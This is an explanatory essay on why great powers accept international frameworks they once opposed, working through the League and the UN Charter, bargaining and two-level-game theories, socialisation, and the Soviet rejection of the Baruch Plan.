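# When great powers accept international frameworks they once opposed, and what this implies for AI

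## What does it mean for a great power to accept a framework it opposed?

An international framework is a treaty, an organisation or a standing agreement that sets rules or procedures for several states. Powerful states sometimes refuse to join one and later change their minds. The Soviet Union turned down a plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency eleven years later. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001 and accepted the Paris Agreement in 2016. Nobody can force such a state to join, so if it does, something must have changed in the framework, in its own politics, or in what it expects to happen if it stays out.

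### From the League of Nations to the United Nations

In the American case, all of these changed between 1919 and 1945. President Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany. Its first twenty-six articles, the Covenant, founded the League of Nations, an organisation meant to prevent another war. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to consent to a treaty, and many of them balked at Article 10. In that article, League members promised "to respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence (reprinted in Arizona State University, 2021). The League's Council would advise them on how to do so.

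The United States would have had a veto in the League. James (2023) points out in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that the League's Council and Assembly could decide almost nothing of substance unless every member at the meeting agreed. But the duty in Article 10 applied without a vote, so a veto could not limit it.

Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, proposed that the Senate consent to the treaty with fourteen reservations. The second (Lodge 1919, in *The Senate and the League of Nations*) rejected any obligation under Article 10 unless Congress voted for action in each case. Wilson called this nullification and asked his supporters to vote against it. The United States Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations* records that on 19 November 1919 the treaty failed by 39 votes to 55 with reservations and by 38 to 53 without them. In March 1920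 a majority of 49 to 35 backed the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of two-thirds.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* concludes from these votes that the treaty would probably have passed if Wilson had compromised. That is likely true of the Senate vote. But the reservations, as drafted in November, also required three of the four main allies to agree. Britain and France had indicated that they would. The third would have had to be Italy or Japan, and another reservation withheld American assent to Japan's gains in the Chinese province of Shantung.

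On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter of the United Nations by 89 votes to 2. Under the Charter, a duty to fight would now begin only with a decision of the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block. Robert Taft, a Republican from Ohio, told the Senate that day that he found "no obligation of any kind on us to vote for sanctions or force" (Congressional Record, 1945). Lodge's second reservation had asked for much the same freedom, although Lodge wanted Congress to exercise it and the Charter left it to whoever instructed the American delegate. Lodge's grandson and namesake, who had also served in the Senate, said that the elder Lodge would have approved. President Harry Truman later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate".

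James shows that the leaders of all four sponsoring powers wanted a veto, although popular accounts often say Joseph Stalin imposed it on reluctant Americans. They quarrelled over the narrower question of whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. At Yalta in February 1945 they agreed that it would abstain from votes about peaceful settlement but not from votes about force. A month earlier, President Franklin Roosevelt had worried about a quarrel between the United States and Mexico coming before a Council in which Washington had no vote. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, was pleased with how well the veto protected national freedom of action. Yet the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) record him accepting the Yalta formula only because there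 was no choice, and asking why one power should be able to stop an investigation.

The veto weakened the United Nations. Taft supported the Charter but thought the veto reduced the organisation, for the time being, to a consulting body whose force "can never be used to solve any major crisis".

Roosevelt had also involved Congress early. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*, the State Department shared a draft charter with members of Congress in early 1943. That autumn the House passed J. William Fulbright's resolution in favour of an international organisation, and the Senate passed Tom Connally's. Connally and Vandenberg then joined the delegation that negotiated the final text in San Francisco, whereas Wilson had taken less influential Republicans to Paris. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* recounts that Vandenberg and the adviser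 John Foster Dulles worked on the questions that concerned Latin America because they expected the Senate to insist on traditional American influence there. When the new president, Truman, asked for the Senate's consent in July, he told the senators that they and the House of Representatives "had a hand in shaping" the proposals behind the Charter (Truman Library, 1945).

The war also made staying out look much less safe than it had in 1919. Senator Vandenberg had opposed American intervention before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, but in a January 1945 speech quoted by the National WWII Museum, he told colleagues that "our oceans have ceased to be moats". Taft still thought the oceans were a great barrier, but he could not rule out that within ten years a sudden air attack might almost destroy the most powerful country in the world.

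Because these changes happened together, we cannot tell from the two votes how much each contributed. They seem to have addressed different groups of opponents. Lodge's followers wanted different terms, and they could have accepted the Charter's. About a dozen senators in 1919 opposed the League in principle and would have rejected any redraft. One of them, William Borah of Idaho, said that the reservations had not met the fundamental objection and that the unanimity rule protected nobody, since Prussia, Austria and Russia had partitioned Poland unanimously. In 1945, the Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) reported that only two senators, the Republicans William Langer and Henrik Shipstead, voted against the Charter. The war is the most likely reason so few opposed it, although turnover also played a part, since Borah had died in 1940.

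### Great powers, rivals and reversals

A great power is a state with enough military and economic strength that others must plan around its choices and cannot force it to join anything. It is not always clear which states qualify. The founders of the United Nations gave permanent seats to five states, but France at first signalled that it would not take one, and Roosevelt for a while wanted Brazil as a sixth.

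A framework does not need a minimum number of members. Cohen (2018), in *Multilateralism's Life Cycle*, treats breadth as relative. A trade pact among twelve countries looks multilateral beside a deal between two, but narrow beside the World Trade Organization, which has 164 members. A rival-led body is an institution that a state's main competitor founded, hosts or largely steers. Neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations was rival-led for the United States, so its decision to join the United Nations in 1945 is an easier case than some others.

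A reversal occurs when a government that refused or blocked a framework later accepts it, its successor or a substitute. "Government" has to include any legislature whose consent the constitution requires, because the United States refused to join the League of Nations even though President Wilson wanted it throughout.

Acceptance can take four forms:

- Joining the same body or treaty. China and France stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and joined it in 1992.
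- Joining a successor arrangement, a later framework on the same problem with a new design. The American entry into the United Nations is the standard example.
- Making a bilateral substitute, in which two rivals do part of a wider framework's work between themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences this way in 1972.
- Following the rules without joining. The United States observes most of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and has never become a party to it.

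Some forms of acceptance bind a state more firmly than others. A government that follows the rules without joining the framework can stop at any time, and it has no vote when the members revise them. A bilateral substitute creates real obligations, but third countries have no say in it. A great power's reversal can therefore solve the problem between two rivals while leaving the framework as weak as before.

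### Objections to the aim, the terms and the leader

Senator Borah objected to the framework's aim. He did not want the United States to sit in judgement on the affairs of Europe and Asia, however the text was worded. Redrafting cannot resolve this kind of objection. A state that holds it will accept the framework only if its interests change, as many Americans thought their country's had after Pearl Harbor, or if somebody offers it something valuable on another matter.

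Opponents who object to a framework's terms accept its purpose but dispute its obligations, costs or voting rules. Lodge, for example, had supported Theodore Roosevelt's earlier call for a League of Peace, but said that Article 10 would put American soldiers "at the disposition of other nations". Negotiators can address such an objection by rewriting the clause.

Sometimes a great power objects to who leads a framework. There is a trace of this in Lodge's last reservation. The British Empire held several seats in the League, and under the reservation the United States would not recognise any League decision in which a member and its dominions and colonies had together cast more than one vote. Soviet negotiators in 1945 were more worried, because they expected to have no allies on the Council, and they fought hardest for a veto without abstention. A veto partly solves this problem, since a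 state that can block decisions does not need to trust the majority, but it still leaves the rival whatever influence comes from hosting the headquarters, choosing the staff or setting the agenda.

Existing members may also be unwilling. In an analysis of more than 200 multilateral economic organisations, *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025) finds that states are much more likely to belong to the same ones if they are allies or vote similarly at the United Nations. Members admit allies faster and on easier terms, while rivals face conditions and delays. A great power outside a rival's institution may therefore have refused to join, or it may never have applied because of the conditions it expected to face.

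Governments do not always state their real objections. In 1919 Joseph Robinson, a Democratic senator, accused enemies of the League of using reservations to do indirectly what they could not do openly, and historians still disagree about whether Lodge acted in good faith. One way to test an objection is to see how the objectors act when they get what they asked for. Most senators who wanted the reservations voted for the treaty once it included them, while Borah's group voted against it with or without them. By that test, the first group's objection to the terms was genuine, whatever Lodge privately hoped for.

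### Signing, ratifying, acceding and leaving

A signature on a major treaty usually means that the government approves the text and intends to seek approval at home, but it does not yet make the state a party. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies treaty law, describes ratification as an international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. In practice, the word also covers the domestic approval that has to come first, such as the vote in the US Senate. However, the *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* from ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre, notes that most routine two-party treaties take effect on signature alone.

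A state that never signed a treaty joins it by accession. This has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, but it is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. Latecomers often join this way, as China and France did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Withdrawal depends mainly on what the treaty allows. The Covenant let members leave after giving notice, and Lodge's first reservation would have made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations before leaving. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. State Department minutes show that small states at San Francisco wanted one because the great powers could veto amendments. Davis reports that exits from international organisations are rare overall.

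A signature alone is weak evidence of acceptance because the person who signs often cannot secure ratification. American negotiators signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919, but the United States never joined the League of Nations. It also signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it. A leader can sign to please allies or a domestic audience and leave the difficult vote to others. Ratification is politically harder, so it is better evidence of acceptance, and conduct in the years afterwards is better evidence still.

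### The cases, including those without a reversal

| Framework or proposal | Who opposed it | Refusal | Acceptance | Form of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | United States | 1919, 1920 | 1945 | Successor: United Nations |
| International Monetary Fund | Soviet Union | 1945 | 1992, by Russia | Same body, after the Soviet Union had dissolved |
| International control of atomic energy (Baruch Plan) | Soviet Union | 1946 | 1957 | Successor: International Atomic Energy Agency |
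| Foreign inspection of armed forces (Open Skies proposal) | Soviet Union | 1955 | 1987 | Bilateral: Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |
| Limits on missile defences | Soviet Union | 1967 | 1972 | Bilateral: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | China, France | 1968 | 1992 | Same treaty |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | United States | 1982 | None | Follows most rules without joining |
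| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | China, India | 1987 | 1991 (China), 1992 (India) | Same treaty, after amendment |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | United States | 2001 | 2016 | Successor: Paris Agreement (left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026) |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | United States, Japan | 2015 | None | None |

The cases that ended in membership do not show, on their own, that better terms bring holdouts in. Negotiators did change the terms before the United States accepted the United Nations and the Paris Agreement, and before China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. But they also rewrote the seabed-mining part of the Law of the Sea Convention in 1994, largely to meet American objections, and the Senate has still not consented.

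Suppose negotiators offer better terms to ten holdouts and four of them join. A historian who studies only those four will find a concession in every case, but the same would be true if one or nine had joined. To learn how often concessions work, the historian also needs to study the holdouts that were offered better terms and stayed out. Studying states that joined without a concession also helps.

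Ten famous cases cannot be used to calculate how often great powers accept frameworks they once opposed. Obscure refusals are less well documented, and some frameworks were never formally refused because their sponsors knew they would be and did not get that far. "None" in the table means none by December 2026, which could still change. China and France took twenty-four years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and Japan have not joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after eleven.

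## What could make joining better than staying out?

A government joins a framework when it expects to do better inside than outside. Its outside option is what it can expect if it stays out, given what the other states then do. A common mistake is to compare membership instead with the world before anyone proposed the framework, which may no longer exist. Once a country's neighbours have formed a trade bloc, for instance, its alternative to joining is to trade from outside, on worse terms than the members give one another.

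Some changes make staying out worse. Other states may go ahead without the holdout and exclude it from their markets or meetings. Leaders may also come to believe that a problem is more dangerous than they had thought, as many American senators did after Pearl Harbor. This new fear favours joining only if they think the framework would reduce the danger, since otherwise they would expect to suffer as much inside it as outside.

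Other changes make membership more attractive. Founders can redesign the terms, for example by adding legal safeguards for weaker states. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, explains that powerful founders do this because cooperation tends to be less effective and less legitimate when those states do not take part willingly. Founders can also offer a side payment, which is money, technology or a concession on another issue. Finally, they can make it easier for parties to check on one another. Inspection exposes some of a secretive government's secrets, so that government has less to lose by joining if the inspection method reveals cheating and little else.

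A new domestic coalition can also reverse the decision to stay out, even if the framework and the outside world haven't changed, because different people are now weighing the options.

### Joining an institution one wishes did not exist

*Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber, 1999) argues that in many cases developing countries joined free trade agreements because their governments feared being left behind while their neighbours went ahead. The usual explanation for these countries' new enthusiasm was that every member gains. Gruber says the neighbours had go-it-alone power, meaning that they could create an institution without the others and so make the others' position outside it worse.

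A small example shows how this works. State A can found an institution, and state B would prefer that nobody did.

| Situation | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 5 | 10 |
| Institution without B | 7 | 4 |
| Institution with B | 9 | 6 |

Once A has founded the institution, B gets 6 inside and 4 outside, so it joins. Nobody has threatened B, but it is still 4 points worse off than if A had done nothing.

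B gives in because A can go ahead without it. A gets 7 from an institution without B and only 5 from no institution, so it will proceed whatever B does. B has a little leverage because its membership is worth 2 points to A, but B would also lose 2 points by staying out.

If A's payoff from going ahead alone were 3 instead of 7, A would do worse alone than with no institution, so its threat to proceed would no longer be credible. If B refused, no institution would be created and B would keep its 10. B could therefore hold out for at least 10, which is 4 more than A first offered.

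B's membership now raises A's payoff from 5 to 9, so A would have to hand over its entire gain of 4 to compensate B. The original institution only moved 4 points from B to A, and the two payoffs add up to 15 with or without it. To win B's willing consent, A needs a design that increases the total. If a better design gave A 12 instead of 9, A could give B anything between 4 and 7 points, and both would be better off than if B stayed out.

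B usually has to guess what A would do alone. Suppose B thinks A will proceed without it with probability *q*. Refusing is then worth 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 6*q*, while joining is worth 6, so B joins if *q* is above two-thirds. Because B acts on its estimate, A may bring B in by looking determined, perhaps by hiring staff and passing the necessary laws early, even if A could not manage alone. B may also refuse because it wrongly doubts that A could.

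Gruber's main case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico signed in 1992. He argues that the Canadian and Mexican governments joined although they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement. Canada fits this description well. Cameron's *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining* reports that Canadian politicians expected neither substantial economic benefits nor more political influence from a three-way agreement. But if Canada had stayed out, a separate American deal with Mexico would probably have eroded the advantage Canada had from its existing trade agreement with the United States.

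Mexico fits Gruber's account less well. *A Recalculation of Interests*, a chapter on Mexican foreign policy, argues that the many accounts of NAFTA as a product of American expansionism largely ignore Mexico's role in initiating the talks. Some economists think the Mexican government also wanted a treaty to make its market reforms harder to undo. A government that asks for an institution does not look much like state B. Gruber could reply that Mexico asked only because the earlier deal between the United States and Canada had already worsened its position. Deciding between these readings would require evidence of what Mexican officials wanted before that deal.

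Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, reviewed the book in which Gruber developed the theory. He praised its account of why states join institutions that they should avoid according to balance-of-power reasoning. But he disagreed with its explanations of two wider trends: institutions have grown in number and strength, and states have become less likely to balance, or combine against the strongest state.

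The payoffs above give some support to Rosecrance's doubt about balancing. B joins because staying outside is worth only 4, which assumes that B and other excluded states cannot build something better. If a rival bloc would be worth 7 to B, B will stay out and found one. Go-it-alone power therefore works only on states that cannot balance effectively, so it cannot explain why states in general stopped balancing. Great powers often can balance effectively. Goddard (2022) notes in *The Outsiders* that the Soviet Union withdrew from Western institutions after the Second World War, especially once the United States launched the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, and turned to consolidating its own sphere in the east.

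The League of Nations also fits the theory poorly. Its founders showed that they could proceed without the United States, but most Americans did not feel much worse off outside, and the country stayed out. To pressure a state into joining, an institution must also hurt those it leaves out, which is hard to do to a large, rich and distant state. Gruber's mechanism seems to explain Canada's decision well, but the decisions of great powers less well.

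Rosecrance's title raises another problem. If power works by changing other states' costs and benefits, a theory of power and an ordinary cost-benefit theory both predict that B signs. They differ on whether B would abolish the institution if it could. A member that gained from joining would keep it, whereas Gruber's B would vote to go back to 10.

Founders have reason to worry about such reluctant members, whose next government may be less willing to tolerate the arrangement. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2005) uses the European Monetary System and the monetary union that replaced it to examine whether unequal power and the threat of political turnover at home shape how states design such institutions. He considers flexibility the most striking feature of the new arrangements. That would make sense if founders expected some members to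 want a way out later.

### When the others need the holdout

Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, try to explain why China has helped to build some international regimes, free-ridden on others and threatened to undermine a few. In their theory, a rising power's approach depends on how good its outside options are compared with those of the established powers, and on whether those powers regard it as indispensable, meaning that the regime cannot achieve its purpose without it.

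| | Others can manage without it | Others need it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor outside options | Invest | Invest |
| Good outside options | Accept | Hold up |

A state with poor outside options will suffer if the regime fails, so it puts money and effort into keeping it going. If a state has good options and the others can manage without it, it accepts what they have built and contributes little. It could threaten to withhold support, but the others would offer nothing to prevent that. If its options are good and the others do need it, it can win concessions by threatening to block the regime. State B was in this position once A's payoff from acting alone fell to 3.

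China's conduct could change without a change in its character. *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, a later book by the same three political scientists, traces its path issue by issue. China moved from acceptance to investment in Central Asian security, from acceptance to hold-up in global finance, and from hold-up to investment in the climate negotiations. On nuclear non-proliferation, it mostly accepted the existing regime but invested selectively in the problem of North Korea. A war there would have been on China's border, and North Korean missiles were giving the United States a reason to deploy missile defences that China feared. Staying out of the talks would not have protected China from either.

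One government behaved very differently on different issues at about the same time, which counts against explanations based on national character. But the theory that outside options explain such behavior is harder to test than it looks. A historian who infers that China had good outside options because it obstructed a negotiation hasn't tested the theory, since any behavior could be explained that way. The historian should measure outside options separately, for example by a country's currency reserves or its expected losses from a warmer climate, and should choose the measure before looking at what the government did.

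Kastner and colleagues wrote about rising powers dealing with institutions that established powers built. An established power dealing with a rival's institution faces the same two questions, but the answers lead it to behave somewhat differently.

An established power usually has institutions of its own, so it tends to have better alternatives to joining. If a rival's body can work without it, the established power has no need to join even as a passive member, because it can stay out and keep using its own institutions. We should expect it to invest in the rival's body only for problems that its own institutions cannot handle.

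A leading power may also care more about control. Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024) argue in *The Cooptation Dilemma* that a leading power that brings others into its order faces a trade-off between including them and controlling the result. They say this is why the United States now contests the inclusive trade institutions it set up and is moving towards more exclusive ones. A government that resents losing control of bodies it founded is unlikely to want to join one where it would start with less control.

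Rivalry makes joining less attractive, because a state's membership also strengthens its competitor. In the first version of the example, B gains 2 points by joining and A gains 2 from having B inside. Suppose B counts each point A gains as a loss of *w* points for itself. Joining is then worth 2 − 2*w* to B, so B still joins if *w* is below 1. But if B's membership gave A 6 points, joining would be worth 2 − 6*w*, and B would refuse once *w* passed one-third. An indispensable state adds the most to an institution, so an indispensable rival has the strongest reason to stay out.

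Davis's finding that alliances are linked to shared membership also suggests that an established power might refuse to join its rival's institution even on terms it would accept from a friendly state. Kastner and colleagues leave this possibility out of their theory, which needs to include it before anyone applies the theory to a rival-led institution.

### A deal must also pass at home

The examples so far treat a state as a single person weighing gains and losses. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. At the first table (Level I), negotiators from different countries reach a tentative agreement, and at the second (Level II), each negotiator's own constituents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse the deal or carry it out.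 The process need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

A country's win-set is the set of all international agreements that would get the necessary majority at home in a simple vote for or against. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose X and Y are dividing 100 points. X's legislature will ratify any deal that gives X at least 40, and Y's will ratify any deal that gives Y at least 30, so X can end up with anything from 40 to 70. If Y's constitution requires a larger majority, which Y can reach only with 50 points or more, X can get only 40 to 50, and Y has gained from its own constraint. If Y needs a majority so large that it would take at least 65 points to reach it, no deal is possible.

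This is why negotiators like to complain about their legislatures. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that a new treaty would have to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators. This requirement also makes other governments wary of dealing with the United States, because a president may sincerely make a promise and be unable to keep it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating.

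Constituents who vote on a treaty can choose only between that treaty and no agreement, so people who would lose little without an agreement will ratify few deals. Putnam suggests that most citizens of a self-sufficient country like the United States are in this position, and that such a country is therefore likely to make fewer international agreements and drive harder bargains in those it makes. But a well-informed legislator may also reject an acceptable treaty in the hope that the other countries will offer a better one. Putnam thinks this is a reasonable interpretation of Lodge's position in 1919.

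Disagreement at home can make a deal easier to reach. Putnam imagines a country that must choose between agreement P, agreement Q and no agreement. Of its voters, 45 per cent like P best and would rather have no agreement than Q. Another 45 per cent like Q best and would rather have no agreement than P. The last 10 per cent prefer Q but would accept P. Either agreement would beat no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator has two possible deals to offer. If 90 per cent of the voters had belonged to the first group, only P could have passed. But this result depends on a simple majority. If ratification needed a two-thirds vote, as it does in the US Senate, neither agreement would pass in the divided country.

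Foreign pressure can also strengthen the domestic supporters of an agreement. Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam found that in each capital a minority had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant but "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus that he privately favoured. An official in the Japanese finance ministry attributed Japan's decision 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to domestic politics, while one at the trade ministry guessed half and half.

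From this point of view, a side payment's usefulness depends on how many votes it wins, which may have little to do with how much it is worth to the country as a whole. A trade concession on a product that matters to a committed free-trader is largely wasted, while a smaller one may win over an undecided senator. Before the vote on the Panama Canal Treaty, the Carter administration offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements.

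Such targeting takes knowledge that governments often lack. Putnam reports that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about politics in one another's capitals. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) also challenges the theory, using new archival research on the talks to end the Vietnam War. Putnam initially assumes that negotiators have no preferences of their own and simply want a deal that their constituents will like, but he later relaxes this. The two-level game is most useful for showing which agreements could pass, and is less reliable as a description of what leaders know or want.

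### Whether taking part changes what officials want

Bargaining theories usually treat a state's goals as fixed. Johnston (2007) argues in *Social States* that participation can change them. He studied Chinese diplomats in four arms control and security forums between 1980 and 2000, and concluded that contact with other officials led them to accept more cooperative commitments, including some that constrained China.

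Johnston distinguishes mimicking, social influence and persuasion. Newcomers who mimic copy what others do because they do not yet know how the institution works. Under social influence, officials conform because they want approval or dislike standing out, though their private views may stay the same. Persuasion changes those views. In an earlier article, *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, Johnston (2001) noted that other theorists had neglected these processes partly because changes in interests and preferences are hard to observe.

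One of the four forums was the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security dialogue that works by consensus. Before China joined in 1994, its analysts and officials mostly thought that such bodies were of little use and that the United States or Japan would dominate them. By 1997 the few Chinese officials and analysts who worked on the forum were talking about "mutual security", the idea that a country is secure only if its neighbours are too. China had also offered to join the Philippines in chairing a working group on confidence-building measures. A senior Canadian official reported that Chinese delegates did not tell Beijing when others suggested the European security conference, which also dealt with human rights, as a model for Asia. They seemed to be protecting the forum from critics in their own government.

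Goddard is more sceptical, arguing that membership changes the methods of ambitious states more than their aims. Prussia was a core member of the Concert of Europe when it went to war in 1864, and Japan was a League member in good standing when it invaded Manchuria in 1931. China had joined more than fifty international organisations by 2000, and in her view membership helped it to challenge the existing order without using force. This does not quite contradict Johnston, who studied diplomats and arms control commitments, because diplomats can change their minds while the leaders above them do not.

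Participation also cannot explain why a state first gets involved, since it affects only states that are already taking part. It could explain why a member later accepts stricter rules, or why a government that has sent observers or joined a looser forum becomes willing to join a more demanding one.

### Evidence that would separate these explanations

A state may reverse its position because it struck a good bargain, because a new coalition won, or because officials learned to cooperate. Each explanation is easy to fit to a reversal after the fact, but they predict different things about timing, who changed position first, and what happens when the rewards stop.

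Suppose a state joins a treaty after the founders amend it. If bargaining alone explains the decision, we would expect its officials to have asked for that change or a similar one, and their private papers should show that they compared the new terms with staying out. We would also expect them to reconsider if the benefit disappears. If domestic politics was decisive, the reversal should follow an election, a change of leader or a new voting rule, and it could happen without any amendment. Any concessions should go to the groups that held the deciding votes, even if different concessions would have been worth more to the country.

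Evidence of changed minds has to meet a higher standard, because a government that is bargaining has good reason to sound persuaded. Johnston looks for officials whose views move towards the institution's after they take part, and whose conduct then changes to match. The setting should also make persuasion plausible, as a small group that deliberates and decides by consensus does, and no material reward or threat should explain the change equally well.

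In China, the keenest promoters of mutual security were foreign ministry specialists and relatively pro-American analysts. The strongest critics of the alliance between the United States and Japan were mostly in the armed forces, where the new language was less popular. Many American officials thought the talk of mutual security was a tactic to discredit US alliances in Asia, but in that case its main promoters should have been the people most hostile to those alliances. Simple deception is therefore less likely. However, the evidence that the diplomats believed what they said is indirect, and it comes largely from conversations with them and with foreign colleagues who liked working with them.

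### Conditions for a reversal

A great power's reversal would contradict the whole approach if the outside option, the terms, the side payments, the means of verification, leaders' beliefs and the domestic coalition had all stayed the same. The claims below are narrower, and a single case can count against any of them.

1. A great power joins when the others can proceed without it and exclusion hurts it more than membership would. A state that stays out in these circumstances contradicts the claim.
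2. A state that objects to the terms joins once the founders change them. This is wrong if the state gets the changes it asked for and still refuses.
3. A side payment brings a state in when it wins over the people whose consent is missing. A payment that does so without producing acceptance is evidence against this, as is one that works although it reaches only those who were already in favour.
4. A government that refuses inspection as too intrusive agrees only after somebody finds a less intrusive method. It would be enough to find a government that later accepted the same inspections, or stricter ones.
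5. Leaders join when they come to see a greater danger and believe that the framework would reduce it. Private papers that show both beliefs in a government that went on refusing would contradict this.
6. When supporters of a framework gain the votes or the authority that ratification requires, the state joins on the existing terms. The claim fails if they have the power to join and still hold out for better ones.
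7. An indispensable state with a good outside option does not join until the founders improve its terms. If it accepts the original offer while its outside option is still good, the claim is false.
8. A great power demands more from a rival-led body than from a similar body under neutral or friendly leadership. A great power that accepts ordinary membership under its rival, after refusing the same terms from others, is a counterexample.
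9. When participation changes minds, the officials who take part change first, and their new views outlast any reward for holding them. If officials who stayed at home changed just as early, or the participants changed back when the rewards stopped, some other explanation is more likely.

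## Why did the Soviet Union reject atomic control in 1946 and join the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957?

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to let an international authority take over its nuclear industry. In 1957 it became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects part of it. The United States, its main rival, had proposed both bodies. By 1957 the Soviet Union had built nuclear weapons and Joseph Stalin had died, and the IAEA asked far less of its members than the 1946 authority would have.

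### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and keep atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Only the United States had the bomb. *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), by Bertrand Goldschmidt, puts the American stock at about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946. Goldschmidt was scientific adviser to the French delegation and later chaired the IAEA's board.

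American policy started from a report that Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power authority, issued in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had inspired much of it. Its central claim was that inspection would not be enough as long as governments owned nuclear plants, because a government could convert a plant to weapons production despite its promises. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's mined uranium and run every plant that could yield material for a bomb. Governments could run less dangerous activities under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would have all of them if the scheme broke down.

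President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher before presenting it on 14 June 1946. A state that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The authority would begin by surveying uranium resources, including those of the Soviet Union. The United States would hand over its technical knowledge first, then its plants and nuclear material, and finally its bombs, a process that could take years.

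*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this order as a hidden American veto. The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could find out where the Soviet mines and plants were and then abandon the scheme with little loss. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, made a similar objection in 1946. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

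Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. The other states would then have to decide for themselves whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule.

### The Soviet counter-proposals

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied to Baruch's proposals on 19 June with a draft convention that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would pass its own laws against violations, effectively policing itself. Negotiators would turn to international controls only once the ban was in force, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had the bomb, so it would have disarmed alone, with no way to check on the Soviet programme. Gromyko later rejected Baruch's proposals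 "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted it.

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko went further and proposed an International Control Commission that would periodically inspect mines, reactors and stocks of nuclear material in every country. Its staff could weigh and analyse material, demand explanations from governments, and open a special investigation if they suspected a violation. The commission would not own or manage anything, and Soviet delegates ruled out continuous inspection because they thought it would turn into management. The Security Council, where the veto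 applied, would decide penalties. The ban on atomic weapons still had to come into force first.

The next day Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Commission spent only a few meetings on the proposals and rejected them in April 1948 by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt had helped draft the reasons for the rejection. He and three other experts argued that the scheme could neither stop governments from diverting civilian material to weapons nor find hidden plants. They also thought it unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that no other nation could make them. He later found this ironic, because 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1986 and so made just such a promise.

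### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet bomb programme is the strongest explanation for the rejection in 1946. Stalin ordered a crash effort two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up less than a week before the Commission voted on the American plan. Under that plan, an international authority would have taken over the reactor while the United States still had its bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin was close to his own bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. The first Soviet test was still more than two and a half years away, so "close" overstates his progress, but he had already committed himself to the project.

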